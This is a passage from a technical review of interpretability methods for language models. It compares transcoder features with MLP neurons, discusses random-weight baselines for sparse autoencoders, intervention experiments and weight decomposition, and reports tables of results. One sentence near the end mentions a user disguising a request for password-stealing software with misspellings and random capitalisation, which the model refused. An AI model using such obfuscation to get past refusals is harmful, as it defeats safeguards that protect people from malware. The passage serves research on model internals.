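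This is good evidence that most non-neuron features don't reproduce the layer's local behaviour. But transcoders are trained to match the layer's outputs, not its slopes, and a straight line can pass close to many points on a curve while having the wrong slope at most of them. A feature could therefore supply roughly the right output wherever it fires and still do badly on this test. The test also favours copies of neurons, because each neuron's own term is part of the layer's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they measured only responses to very small changes, not to larger interventions.

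They did remove features for one task, addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in one layer that the model relies on to add numbers. A transcoder for that layer had 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the neurons, and the other 24 matched less well.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
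| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 weaker matches had no noticeable effect, but the table shows that removing them after the 63 copies lowers accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. This casts doubt on Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that the weaker matches are probably artefacts of incomplete training. They may carry the same information as the copies, so that the model can do without either group more easily than without both.

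### Do they recur when training is repeated?

If a transcoder recovers concepts that the layer represents, training it again from a different random start should produce roughly the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initialisation. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a similarity above 0.7 to the corresponding vectors of a feature in the other run. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

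| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Recurring features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 16,500 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Almost all neuron features recur, but very few other features do. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. With a million features, the transcoder had 22,000 recurring ones, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's neurons once per sign.

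JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, but there were only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the recurring features therefore matched no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This is the largest gap in their case against non-neuron features. The Jacobian comparison above used JumpReLU transcoders, so features that fit the layer's local behaviour poorly may still be reproducible, which would be surprising if they were arbitrary.

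Random initialization explains part of the instability in TopK transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features' initial encoder vectors with their vectors after 15,000 training steps. Features that matched a neuron had turned nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs, where two unrelated directions would be close to 0. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had turned a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

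Two features that learned the same thing can still look different because their encoder vectors retain part of their random initialisation. Suppose two encoder vectors have identical learned parts, and each has a similarity of a to its own starting direction. The similarity between them is then about 1 − a². If a is 0.6, this is 0.64, and the pair fails the seed test. Any feature with a above about 0.55 would fail. That includes a good share of the non-neuron features, whose values of a covered almost the whole range, with a median of 0.48. The seed test therefore probably understates how much two runs have in common, and its result isn't independent of the finding about initialisation.

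A transcoder's initial weights also affect how many of its features resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder vector to a randomly chosen neuron direction with a little noise, and every decoder vector to zero. The share of features whose encoder vector had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. For decoder vectors, which had to learn their directions, it rose from 12% to 93%. In a comparison with 32 active features, the unexplained variance rose only from 19.5% to 20.9%. Two transcoders can thus have quite different features but nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one set of features over the other.

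Features that don't match any one neuron often fire alongside particular neurons. In one of the ordinary TopK transcoders, when a feature fired, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the layer's 128 strongest 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. This average includes neuron features, but they were a small minority of that transcoder's features, so many of the others must also have some connection to individual neurons.

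### What transcoders add

Even a neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, even when only the 32 strongest neurons on each token count as active. The feature fires in a subset of the contexts where the neuron does, which could make it easier to interpret.

In the sorting test, neurons did as well as transcoder features only on their strongest activations, which suggests that a narrower range of activations helps. That test used no human raters, and Shabalin and Piotrowski otherwise studied only strong activations, so their work is of little help in interpreting a weakly active neuron.

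Later work defends neurons as a basis for interpretation by looking at what they output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons can be described concisely and that their firing is predictable. Even if a neuron contributes only one concept at a time, it is still ambiguous until someone works out which concept that is.

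Transcoders have a clearer advantage for specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues using only the best single neuron or transcoder feature for each task. Neurons did better on average in every model. In Gemma 3 4B, their mean AUC was 0.877, against 0.849 for transcoder features. The exceptions were mostly tasks that involved recognising two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 phrases such as "public health". Half of the examples for each phrase contained it, and the others contained only one of its two words.

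Probes on neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988 on these phrases, but a unit can score well on such a test without representing the concept. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore took the best single unit from the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase.

| Units | Phrases found in the strongest example |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
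| Gemma 3 4B, public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, TopK transcoder trained at several widths at once | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The large contrast in Gemma 3 4B comes from early layers, where transcoders copy few neurons. But the two Qwen transcoders recognised phrases about equally well despite very different match rates, so using a transcoder does not guarantee finding phrase features. The last row comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which divides an MLP layer into many small ones and uses only a few of them on each token. Such a layer has many more neurons, and some of them seem to specialise in phrases.

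In another example, a transcoder separated the meanings of polysemantic neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on that word, and none of them stood for "red" alone:

- Neuron 5039 also fires on words such as "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 fires on many colours and on the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 fires on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

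One of their TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". For one such feature, the decoder vector was close to a weighted sum of neurons' output vectors:

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

The similarity between this sum and the decoder vector was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature seems to combine a neuron that responds to "red" among other things with one that responds to colours, leaving "red" as their shared meaning, as we would hope if concepts are spread over several neurons. Yet Google's public transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features in the corresponding circuit, including one that responded to both "red" and "transparent". One example can't show how often transcoders separate meanings like this, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents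 the features they found.

### Running the model on neurons or on features

If a set of units captures what a layer does, the model should still work when those units replace the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with thresholded neurons using unexplained variance, which measures the error in the MLP layers' outputs, and KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones.

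Simply discarding all but the strongest neurons worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. The unexplained variance exceeded 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

ŷ = W y + b

Here y is the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although the transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs much more accurately. The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input made the outputs more accurate but didn't improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that transcoders use some of their capacity to reproduce parts of the output that don't affect the model's predictions.

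That inference is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards neurons. Their correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained only to reproduce outputs. The correction also changes each neuron's output direction from its value vector v_i to W v_i. Each neuron still has a single output direction, but because that direction is now learned, the replacement no longer consists only of parts of the original model.

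Some transcoders did better on the replacement score, a measure designed for tracing circuits. It is the share of influence on the model's answer that passes through the chosen units instead of through the error they leave unexplained. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma scored higher than thresholded neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested mainly English text and base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Nearly all their transcoders were for dense models, although many current open models use mixtures of experts. They trained two transcoders for one layer of a mixture-of-experts model, and only 26% of the layer's neurons had a matching feature when training started from random encoder vectors, compared with 44% when it started from neuron directions.

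## Whether an interpretable feature is a concept the model uses

Suppose a transcoder feature fires on the names of months. A researcher would need different evidence to show that the feature has a clear description, that the model represents months as a concept, and that the model uses this concept to make its predictions.

To support the description "names of months", the researcher only has to show that it predicts where the feature fires on new text, including where the feature fires weakly. The tests in the previous sections mostly measure this kind of prediction.

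To show that the model represents months, the researcher also has to rule out that the feature would have appeared even if the model had learned nothing about them. Even a network with random weights gives "March" and "April" different vectors, so a feature can detect one of these words there too. The researcher could support the claim by showing that the feature is missing when the network is untrained, that it reappears when the transcoder is retrained, and that the same training method finds the right concepts in data where they are known.

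To show that a model uses the concept a feature seems to represent, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and find that the model's predictions change in the way the feature's description implies. A change in the output isn't enough, because adding a large vector to the residual stream can alter what a model writes even if the model never produces that vector on its own. A transcoder may also compute its output differently from the MLP layer it imitates.

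### Recovering known concepts

Nobody can directly check how many of a language model's concepts a set of features captures, because there is no complete list of those concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, one for each concept, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the number of concepts in the data and the approximate number in each vector.

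In the more realistic version of the experiment, some concepts were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

These two results are compatible because a few common concepts make up most of the data. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of occurrences. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance and still miss most of the concepts, including the rare ones a researcher may most want to find.

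The test was hard because 20 active concepts is a lot for 100 dimensions. The overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.1, so 20 of them produce interference of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 in the reading of any other concept. About 40 absent concepts would then have readings above 1, the typical strength of a concept that is present. But this interference doesn't fully explain the failure. When Korznikov and colleagues made all concepts equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. On the same data, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens instead of on each token, explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 concepts out of 3,200.

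Reconstruction accuracy was also a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the right concepts in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a dataset with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and about 34 concepts active at a time. Some concepts tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a broader one does, as a golden retriever is always a dog. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups must reconstruct the activations without the other features, matched the true concepts best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the activations better by fitting the noise that superposition creates, without learning the true concepts.

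### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where they couldn't check the features against known concepts. Instead, they prevented parts of each SAE from learning and measured how much worse its scores became. Their main tests used the residual stream in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on probing, which here uses a single feature.

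| What training could change | Variance explained | Probing | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Everything, but decoder vectors had to stay close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Everything except the decoder vectors, which stayed random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the encoder vectors, which stayed random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a detection test of interpretability on 200 random features from each SAE, the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting vectors. With that limit, Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any decoder vector could line up exactly with a given concept's direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

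The experiment shows that a feature can fire for a clear reason while its decoder vector points mostly in an arbitrary direction. It doesn't show that random features are as easy to interpret as trained ones, because these features were only partly random. A decoder vector with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, so it could learn a good deal. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn. It determines when a feature fires, which is all the interpretability score tests. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

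The other near matches are also weaker than they look. No single restricted SAE came close on every test, and the best one at probing was among the worst at editing. The fully trained SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because half of the editing score is for leaving other facts unchanged. In a later layer of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which reflects the difficulty of editing there more than how the SAEs compare.

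Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and don't claim that these gaps would be the same size for them. But for transcoders too, a high score is evidence for a feature only if a version with random parts scores much lower. Transcoders may have a similar problem, since many features in the TopK transcoders of Shabalin and Piotrowski kept encoder vectors close to their random starting values. Unlike the features of an SAE on the residual stream, a transcoder's features can also be compared with the neurons of the layer it imitates. A random vector would almost never match a neuron in both its input and output weights, so the random baselines give reason to doubt only the features that don't match a neuron.

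Another way to test what a score means is to train SAEs on a language model whose weights have been randomised. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, these SAEs got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models. The real models' features could still be meaningful, because one model might score highly with features that detect single words and the other with features that detect topics. Heap and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how abstract features are. A feature that detects one word can come straight from the input, but it is much harder to see how random weights would produce one that detects sarcasm.

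### Unstable, split and incomplete features

If a method discovers concepts that are already in the model, running it twice should give similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues list this among several instabilities. For transcoders, the similarity between runs depends on how one trains and compares them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that few features other than copies of neurons recurred in wide TopK transcoders. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small four-layer model and matched each feature with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When they trained transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions instead of each layer's output,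 the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

Features that differ between runs aren't necessarily wrong. Two transcoders may divide the same concept in different ways, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. But if one run has a feature for spring months and another has a feature for months with 31 days, neither feature is good evidence that the model groups months that way.

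Feature splitting creates the same uncertainty within a single run. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features had positive connections to the same later features, so they combined the three by hand into a "supernode". This makes the explanation easier to read, but it means the researchers chose the concept that the transcoder was supposed to find.

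Splitting is more common in larger transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. For 57% of the features in the smaller one, the larger one had more than one feature with a similar decoder vector (similarity above 0.5). They take this to confirm that the larger transcoder splits features. However, they compared only decoder vectors, which determine what a feature writes. A layer might promote the same word for two separate reasons, and it would then be correct for each to have its own feature.

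Absorption, described earlier, leaves gaps in general features. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppose a researcher labels it "US cities" and switches it off to test whether the model uses that concept to answer questions about New York. The answers wouldn't change, because the feature wasn't active, and the misleading label could lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use the concept.

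### Changing features inside the model

The best evidence that transcoder features are concepts the model uses comes from experiments that change them. One of the clearest examples is the addition 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues traced two main routes to the answer, one that works out the last digit and one that estimates the size of the sum. If the model works this way, disrupting the first route should change only the last digit. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 from 59 twice. When they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92 (from 6 + 6). The two routes seem to be separate, but the explanation didn't predict exactly what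 would happen in the last-digit route.

Examples like this are persuasive because random features would be unlikely to affect one digit without affecting the other. But Ameisen and colleagues had a lot of freedom in designing these experiments. They usually changed several features together, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so they used negative values, which the features never have in normal operation. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest continues to work when the features are off.

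They also tested the connections between features more systematically. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which active features contribute to which. They expressed the absolute strength of each connection into a feature as a fraction of the total for that feature. To calculate one feature's influence on another, they multiplied the fractions along each path between them and added up the results. If feature A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40% of C's, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to A's influence on C.

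Ameisen and colleagues then switched off each feature in the original model and measured how much the later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the average rank correlation between the influence shown in the graphs and the actual change was 0.72. Few pairs of features had high influence but no real effect, or the reverse. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter, but the comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a feature strengthens or weakens another. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match, so the real test is whether effects that pass through an intermediate feature match too.

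In a further experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the transcoder's version of the computation with the model's own. They replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, froze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps, and added back the transcoder's error on the prompt, so this version gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. They then altered the activations in both versions. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

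The two versions diverged further with every layer. Their vectors' directions drifted apart gradually, but their sizes could become very different, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the rescaling steps caused the size differences, since the original model can use those steps to correct a vector that has grown too long. If so, part of the failure comes from the test rather than the features. Even so, a graph's short paths are much more reliable than its long ones.

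### The part that features leave out

The transcoder in these experiments also leaves some of the computation unexplained. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% in the smaller 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. This test was demanding because they had excluded prompts where the original model was very confident or wrong.

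On a single prompt, they add the error to the graph as extra nodes that influence features but have no explanation themselves. They summarise how much these nodes matter in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the features' inputs that comes from other features or from the text, with the important features counting for more. The replacement score, which Shabalin and Piotrowski also used, counts only influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the text. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

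| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. In the comparison mentioned earlier, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence remains after 2.3 steps. The same calculation for per-layer transcoders gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both results are close to the scores in the table. The cross-layer transcoder also did better on average across many prompts, but its advantage depends heavily on its shorter paths and is a real improvement only if the original model takes equally few steps.

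Sometimes the errors hide the whole explanation. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and random capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### When a transcoder takes a different route

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer accurately in a way that the layer itself doesn't work. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per number:

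y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse lists finds exactly these units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was one particular list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this list and outputs all three ones. The sparsity penalty favours this because the list now needs one active feature instead of three. The new feature is easy to describe and contributes to the right output, but the original network has no special response to that list.

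Changing the first number from 1 to 0.9 shows the difference. In the original network, only the first output falls. In the transcoder, the feature for the whole list becomes less active, so all three outputs fall. When Olah penalized the transcoder for responding to small changes differently from the original network, the false feature disappeared. That works in a toy model, but Olah doubts that a transcoder for a real layer should match these responses perfectly, since some are side effects of superposition.

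Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model by merging two of its steps into one feature. Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Texas in an early layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. Per-layer transcoders need a feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that fires on Dallas and writes "Texas" in the early layer and "Austin" in the later one. This takes one fewer active feature, and the usual penalty for the extra decoder vector is small. Both kinds of transcoder give the right answer on ordinary text. But if a researcher removes "Texas" between the two layers, the original model should no longer arrive at Austin, while the cross-layer transcoder still does.

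*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model that computes a logical formula in known steps. Commonly used sparsity penalties encouraged the cross-layer transcoder to replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results. The paper also presents preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behaviour. One can't tell which explanation is wrong without knowing how the model works. Shortcuts aren't inevitable, since the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept Texas as a separate step between Dallas and Austin. But short paths aren't evidence for cross-layer transcoders, because the training method encourages them whether or not the model uses them.

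### Decomposing the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a third option besides reading neurons and training a replacement. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides the model's own weights into simple parts and looks for the few that matter on each token.

It starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ, called a subcomponent, reads from the direction v_c and writes in the direction u_c, much as a transcoder feature reads from its encoder vector and writes along its decoder vector. But a subcomponent has no nonlinearity of its own. The original neurons stay between the MLP layer's two matrices. The subcomponents and the small remainder Δ add up to exactly the original weights. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts in superposition.

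A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing all or any fraction of the subcomponent should not change the model's prediction. Training therefore shrinks the unimportant subcomponents by varying amounts and penalises any change in the output. Some of these amounts are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most. Further penalties limit the number of important subcomponents and how often each one is important.

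Testing many combinations is meant to keep the method from producing parts that the model doesn't have. Suppose the method split one mechanism into ten near copies, each marked as important only on its own kind of text. On any given token, nine of them would count as unimportant, so training could leave them switched on. The layer's output would then be up to ten times too large, which would increase the output penalty. A transcoder isn't tested this way, because its inactive features are always at zero.

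In practice, the method split its units much less than transcoders did. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. When they matched the smallest version with the largest, 2.7% of subcomponents had several counterparts, compared with 57% for transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a model with 67 million parameters and four layers, tiny by current standards. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents. An average of 205, counting those in attention layers, were important on each token. A language model was given several texts that made the same subcomponent important, plus one that didn't, and tried to pick out the odd one. It did about as well with subcomponents as with transcoder features, once the researchers had discarded importances below 0.1. Neurons also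 become easier to interpret when one ignores their weak activations, but here the discarded values made little difference to the decomposed model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At the same sparsity, VPD worsened predictions less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This comparison favoured VPD because it is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. So the researchers also trained transcoders on the final predictions, using either clean inputs from the original model or inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss when these transcoders were tested on the kind of input they were trained on and on the other kind.

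| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has an overall lead. Transcoders match or beat it in the conditions they were trained for, but fail badly in the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each layer. This is a convincing criticism of transcoders trained on final predictions, but it applies less to standard transcoders, which have to match every layer's output and so have less room to compensate.

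Editing a subcomponent changes the model itself, so subcomponents also allow a direct test of whether the model uses them. One subcomponent was important when the model had started a text emoticon and had to choose the face. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction it writes to promote the letter "o", as in a surprised face, and the model became more likely to write "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but other text more. The researchers chose this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit can work but not how often it would.

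Using the model's own weights doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with non-zero importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training. They also ran an adversarial search for supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would change the output most. After 20 steps of search, removing them changed the output only moderately (a KL divergence of 0.8), but after 320 steps it destroyed the output (a divergence of 40). They argue that requiring complete resistance to such attacks would be too strict, because some harmful combinations depend on tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

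The decomposition also varied more between runs than standard transcoders did. The average similarity between runs was about 0.5 for the vectors that subcomponents read and write, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoder features. Some subcomponents in earlier decompositions also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their activation was positive or negative, an ambiguity they share with gated neurons.

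Finally, subcomponents don't remove the difficulty that led researchers to transcoders. One subcomponent's output still passes through the MLP layer's neurons, where it combines with the outputs of others. Bushnaq and colleagues can estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but they haven't yet explained what the neurons compute from the combined input.
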